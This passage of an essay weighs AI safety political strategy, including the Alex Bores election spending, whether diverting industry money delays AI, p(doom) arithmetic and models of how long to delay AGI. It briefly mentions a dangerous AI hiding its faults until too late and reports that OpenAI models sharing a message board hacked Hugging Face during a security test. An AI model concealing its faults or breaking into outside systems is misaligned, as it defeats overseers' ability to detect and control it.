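Short timelines also matter because political gains are slow. In *Consider donating to Alex Bores, author of the RAISE Act*, Neyman wrote in October 2025 that major AI safety laws could not yet pass Congress, but he thought this might change if people became more frightened of AI or a friendlier administration took office in 2029. He also attributed half of Bores's estimated value to later jobs outside Congress. Someone who expects an AI takeover within three years, as Paul Christiano fears, should therefore at least halve the estimate.

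Some alternatives are slower still. A programme that trains policy staff may need years before its graduates have any influence, so short timelines could make spending on an election look better by comparison. Diversion is fast, since a donor who gives money to a super PAC can no longer invest it in AI. But if AI will arrive soon, companies are probably already spending heavily on it, so each diverted dollar delays it less.

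*Enough about AI timelines* argues that people should choose demands that make sense on any timeline, such as a pause, instead of changing strategy whenever a new model appears. Demanding a pause does make sense on many timelines, but some ways of winning one are slower than others. The post recommends calling members of Congress, which takes an afternoon, whereas replacing a member takes up to two years.

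Pessimists can also tolerate more backlash. Suppose a campaign has a 10% chance of raising humanity's chance of survival by ten percentage points, and a 90% chance of causing a backlash that cuts the chance of survival by a tenth. The expected gain from success is one point. Someone with a p(doom) of 90% expects to lose 0.9 points from the backlash, so the campaign is just worthwhile. Someone with a p(doom) of 10% expects to lose 8.1 points and should oppose it.

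This argument works only if the pessimist has no better plan that a backlash could ruin. Bostrom lists several ways a campaign for a pause could backfire. If nobody heeds the warnings and no catastrophe follows, the people who gave them lose credibility. If a pause comes too early, the public may decide it was pointless and refuse a later one that would have helped. AI companies may unite in self-defense and sideline safety researchers. Someone whose only hope is a strict ban in a few years has a lot to lose from these outcomes. Bostrom also notes that a failed campaign could do some good, because governments may fund safety research as a more acceptable alternative to a pause.

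### Whether research without rules raises the risk

Some pessimists go further and argue that technical research could make things worse. *Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy* starts from four premises:

1. Companies with more capable AI improve it faster, because they attract more investment and their AI helps with the research.
2. Careful companies improve their AI more slowly than careless ones.
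3. Careless companies are more likely to kill everyone.
4. Without strong advocacy, careful companies adopt more of the new safety methods than careless ones do.

If all four are true, each new safety method slows the careful companies and gives the careless ones a growing lead. The post concludes that when regulation is weak, strong research is more dangerous than weak research. The best combination is strong research with rules that every company has to follow.

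An invented example shows how this could happen even if the research succeeds. Suppose a careful company and a careless one are equally likely to build superintelligence first, with a 5% chance of catastrophe if the careful one does and 30% if the careless one does. The overall risk is 17.5%. New research then lowers the careful company's risk to 3%, but the extra testing reduces its chance of being first to 40%:

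0.4 × 3% + 0.6 × 30% = 19.2%

The overall risk has risen, but if the careless company adopts just enough of the research to lower its own risk from 30% to 27%, the total falls to 17.4%, slightly below where it started. So the argument depends on careless companies ignoring nearly all of the research.

They haven't always done so. Training from human feedback, which Christiano invented partly as safety research, spread through the industry because it made products better. The argument is stronger for methods that only add tests and delays, since those are less attractive.

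The post's writer thinks the second premise may be the weakest. Research might make safety tests cheaper, and a careless company might lose more time to accidents than a careful one loses to testing. Business customers might prefer a safer supplier. The writer answers that customers worry more about leaked data than extinction, and that a dangerous AI might hide its faults until it is too late to fix them. As evidence that caution is expensive, the writer notes that the American government labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk, which kept federal contractors from using its products. But the writer concedes that the leading companies still have similar capabilities despite their different attitudes to safety, so any penalty for caution has so far been small.

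Even if the argument is right, it doesn't support fights that the safety side expects to lose, because the remedy is a rule that binds careless companies and a lost fight doesn't produce one. The post recommends more lobbying, advocacy and policy work, preferably without cutting research budgets.

### What 5.8 minutes of delay would be worth

The Bores race gives a rough estimate of how long diverting money to politics delays AI. AInauten's *The $27 million AI proxy war over Alex Bores*, citing election filings, reports spending of $19.26 million for Bores and $8.15 million against him. The four largest technology companies invest about $1.4 million a minute. If every dollar spent against Bores would otherwise have gone into building AI, and progress is proportional to spending, the race delayed AI by about 5.8 minutes.

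Suppose also that a year's delay would cut the risk of catastrophe by ten percentage points, which is optimistic. A year has 525,600 minutes, so the race reduced the risk by:

10 × 5.8 ÷ 525,600 ≈ 0.00011 percentage points

By Neyman's revised figures, spending $350,000 on trying to win lowers the risk by 0.0002 points. At that rate, $19.26 million would lower it by about 0.011 points, 100 times the reduction from diversion.

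Returns fall as spending rises, so nobody could have spent $19 million at that rate. But even if the average dollar did only a tenth as much as Neyman estimated, trying to win would still be ten times better than diversion.

A higher p(doom) can't close the gap between diversion and trying to win. If someone is certain of doom and thinks a one-year delay would remove the danger completely, a year is worth 100 points to them instead of ten. Even then, diversion does only a tenth as much per dollar as Neyman's estimate for trying to win. To prefer diversion, a donor has to think Neyman greatly overestimated what Bores could do in Congress.

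Other people's benchmarks lead to a similar conclusion. A reader of Neyman's original post mentioned two limits on spending to reduce existential risk by 0.01 percentage points: $100 million for a good bet, and roughly $3.5 billion as the most the reduction is worth. At Neyman's revised figures, supporting Bores costs $17.5 million for the same reduction, which is below both limits. Diversion costs about $1.75 billion, which is above the first limit but below the second. A commenter on *Thresholds #1* thought work on slowing AI could cost as little as $1 million. If so, that work must be far more effective than provoking attack advertisements.

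These prices are very rough. In a 2025 comment on *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?*, Michael Dickens warned that readers would disagree widely about the inputs to any such estimate and that changing them would radically change the results. A factor of 100 is large enough to remain despite some errors, but not despite errors in every input at once.

### When time itself is the goal

Someone who thinks doom is nearly certain may value a delay whether or not it lowers the risk, because everyone would live longer. A delay of 5.8 minutes would give 8.2 billion people a combined total of about 90,000 more years of life. At $19.26 million, that costs about $213 per year of life.

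That could look cheap even compared with the best health charities. The commenter on *Thresholds #1* points out that short timelines make ordinary life-saving less cost-effective. If a charity saves a child's life for $5,000 and AI kills everyone five years later, each year of life costs $1,000, nearly five times as much as in the Bores race.

But the $213 figure holds only if all of the industry's money would otherwise have gone into building AI. The table shows the result if only part of it would have.

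| Displaced share | Delay | Fall in risk, if a year is worth ten points | Cost of lowering the risk by 0.01 points | Cost of a person-year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5.8 minutes | 0.00011 points | $1.75 billion | $213 |
| 10% | 35 seconds | 0.000011 points | $17.5 billion | $2,130 |
| 1% | 3.5 seconds | 0.0000011 points | $175 billion | $21,300 |

The bottom row is probably closest to what happened, because Leading the Future's money came mainly from private fortunes. In that row, the race costs more than 20 times as much per year of life as the health charity. A year of delay could also be worth much less than ten points. At 0.1 points, the costs in the fourth column would be 100 times higher, but the last column would stay the same.

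People who value time for its own sake also have a strong reason to try to win. If a 60-day waiting period for new models would delay superintelligence by 126 days, a campaign has to raise the proposal's chance of becoming law by only one in 31,000 to match those 5.8 minutes. It is hard to be sure that a campaign has even that much effect, but a donor who thinks it doesn't should also doubt that it frightens the industry into spending.

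The calculation also leaves out the people whom a successful superintelligence might save. Bostrom notes that about 170,000 people die every day, or nearly 700 in 5.8 minutes. He assumes that superintelligence could cure ageing and give people a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If so, those 700 people would lose roughly 960,000 years of life between them, more than ten times the 90,000 that everyone else gains.

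They lose those years only if superintelligence goes well, so p(doom) matters here. At a p(doom) of 50%, the expected loss is 480,000 years, and the delay does more harm than good. The gain and the loss are equal at a p(doom) of about 91%. Below that, a donor who accepts Bostrom's assumptions can't justify a delay by the extra time alone and has to believe that the delay makes AI safer. Someone who doubts that AI will ever let people live for centuries would put the threshold lower.

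### Models of how long to wait

Several writers have tried to work out how long humanity should wait before building artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, waiting makes AGI safer but leaves humanity exposed to other dangers, such as nuclear war. In one example, the risk from AGI falls by 10% a year, while other dangers carry a 0.1% risk of extinction each year. Waiting is then worthwhile until the risk from AGI falls to about 1%. At that point, another year of waiting lowers it by 0.1 percentage points, just enough to offset that year's risk from other dangers.

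With these numbers, someone whose p(doom) starts at 50% should want to wait about 37 years, and someone who starts at 90% should want to wait about 43. Nearly doubling p(doom) adds less than six years to the ideal wait, although it nearly doubles the value of the first year of waiting, from 5 percentage points to 9.

The model also shows why some developers won't wait that long. A government is more likely than humanity to be destroyed in any given year, so one that cares mostly about its own survival accepts a higher risk from AGI. If it put its chance of being destroyed at 1% a year, it would launch AGI when the risk from AGI was still about 9%.

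Bostrom's paper is much more favourable to speed. He counts only the interests of people who are already alive, and assumes they would live another 40 years on average without superintelligence. Launching it at once then gives them longer lives on average than never launching it, unless the risk of annihilation is above about 97%. When safety improves over time, some delay is often worthwhile, but usually less than ten years. The best delay is longest when safety improves slowly but steadily, because there is little need to wait if it improves quickly and little to gain from waiting if it barely improves. But if the risk is extremely high and research can't reduce it, the best choice in his model is never to launch.

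The timing of a delay also matters. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after developers finish an AGI but before they release it, because researchers can then test the real system and use it in their work. He suggests weeks or months of very rapid progress, followed by about a year of fast progress. He therefore prefers pausing at that stage to slowing progress toward it, and in some of his scenarios the best plan is to speed up now and pause later. Diverting money from AI companies in 2026 slows progress toward AGI, so it has little value in Bostrom's model and is sometimes harmful.

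In *Full speed ahead*, Olle Häggström calls the case for accelerating AI "abhorrent" in present circumstances. The biggest disagreement may be over whether to count future generations. Bostrom's paper leaves them out, and he acknowledges that his 2003 work, which included them, reached a very different conclusion. If a catastrophe would prevent trillions of future lives, a small reduction in risk can justify even a very long delay.

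Diverted campaign money can't produce the years of delay that many people who want a slowdown have in mind. Axios' *First look* (2026), for example, describes a proposal from the AI Futures Project to delay superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, forcing companies to be more open and spreading power among more companies and countries.

### What people would do with the time

If 2,000 people around the world work on AI safety, a delay of 5.8 minutes gives them a combined total of about eight days of one person's work. The $19 million spent on Bores could instead have paid at least 19 senior researchers for a year, which is roughly a thousand times as much research. Even if good researchers are so scarce that most of the money would have been wasted, hiring would still have produced far more safety work than the delay did.

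Recent events suggest that extra time could be useful. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Zvi Mowshowitz describes how OpenAI trained models for months while the models had access to what was in effect a shared message board. The company found out only after its models had hacked the AI company Hugging Face during a security test. A slower schedule might have given staff a better chance to notice, but they had already had months, so a delay without closer supervision might not have helped.

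### Who slows down

Delay can also raise the risk if it makes a careless company, such as the one in the earlier example, more likely to win the race. A law can slow every company it covers, while a campaign takes money only from those who choose to spend on it.

The biggest spenders in the Bores race were on the safety side. Rogelberg describes the race as a proxy war between Anthropic and OpenAI. If every dollar spent against Bores counts as a dollar taken from AI development, so should the $19.26 million spent for him. If that money had come from Anthropic's computing budget, it would have paid for just over four hours of computing. Anthropic barred the use of its gifts in elections, and most of the other donors were spending their own money, so the spending probably had almost no effect on the company. But a donor who considers Anthropic the most careful developer shouldn't want political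 spending to come out of AI development.

In the comments on Zvi's 2025 post, Thane Ruthenis welcomed a slowdown of American labs and gave little weight to the idea that those labs are more careful. Ruthenis thought even a policy that slowed the United States and helped other countries could be good, because the others would use the chips and talent less well. Ruthenis also thought Chinese companies mostly follow American ones and have little interest in racing to AGI unless the Americans persuade them there is a race. Another commenter disagreed, pointing out that the Chinese company DeepSeek had an innovative design and a founder who had set out to overcome China's reluctance to innovate.

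Other developers are now close behind. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, take to match the earlier scores of the best closed models. On December 3, 2026, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind.

The measured gap depends on the tests. Epoch AI found an average gap of four months for the first part of 2026. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers may be tuning their models to the public questions, in which case the true gap is larger than the public scores suggest. It could also be smaller if a foreign company has a better model that it hasn't released.

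The gap limits what the United States can achieve by slowing down alone. Suppose American companies stop improving their models for 180 days while Kimi's developer, 93 days behind, continues at full speed. It would catch up after 93 days, so the pause would delay the world's best AI by 93 days and end with a Chinese company 87 days ahead.

If Ruthenis is right that Chinese companies mostly follow, they would slow down once they had less to copy. At half speed, Kimi's developer would make 90 days of progress during the halt and finish it three days behind the leader, so the halt would still cause the full 180-day delay. Raschka's figures measure how quickly other companies catch up with a leader that keeps advancing, so we can't use them to tell how fast those companies would go if the leader stopped.

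Open weights make a long delay harder to maintain, because no government can recall every copy of a published model. If open models become dangerous during an American pause, people worldwide could run them without the safeguards the pause was meant to provide.

A delay of a few minutes is far too short to change who leads in AI, but a law that slowed American developers by months might. A person with a high p(doom) who wants a delay longer than the American lead needs foreign developers to slow down too, and an American super PAC can help with that only by electing people who would negotiate an agreement.
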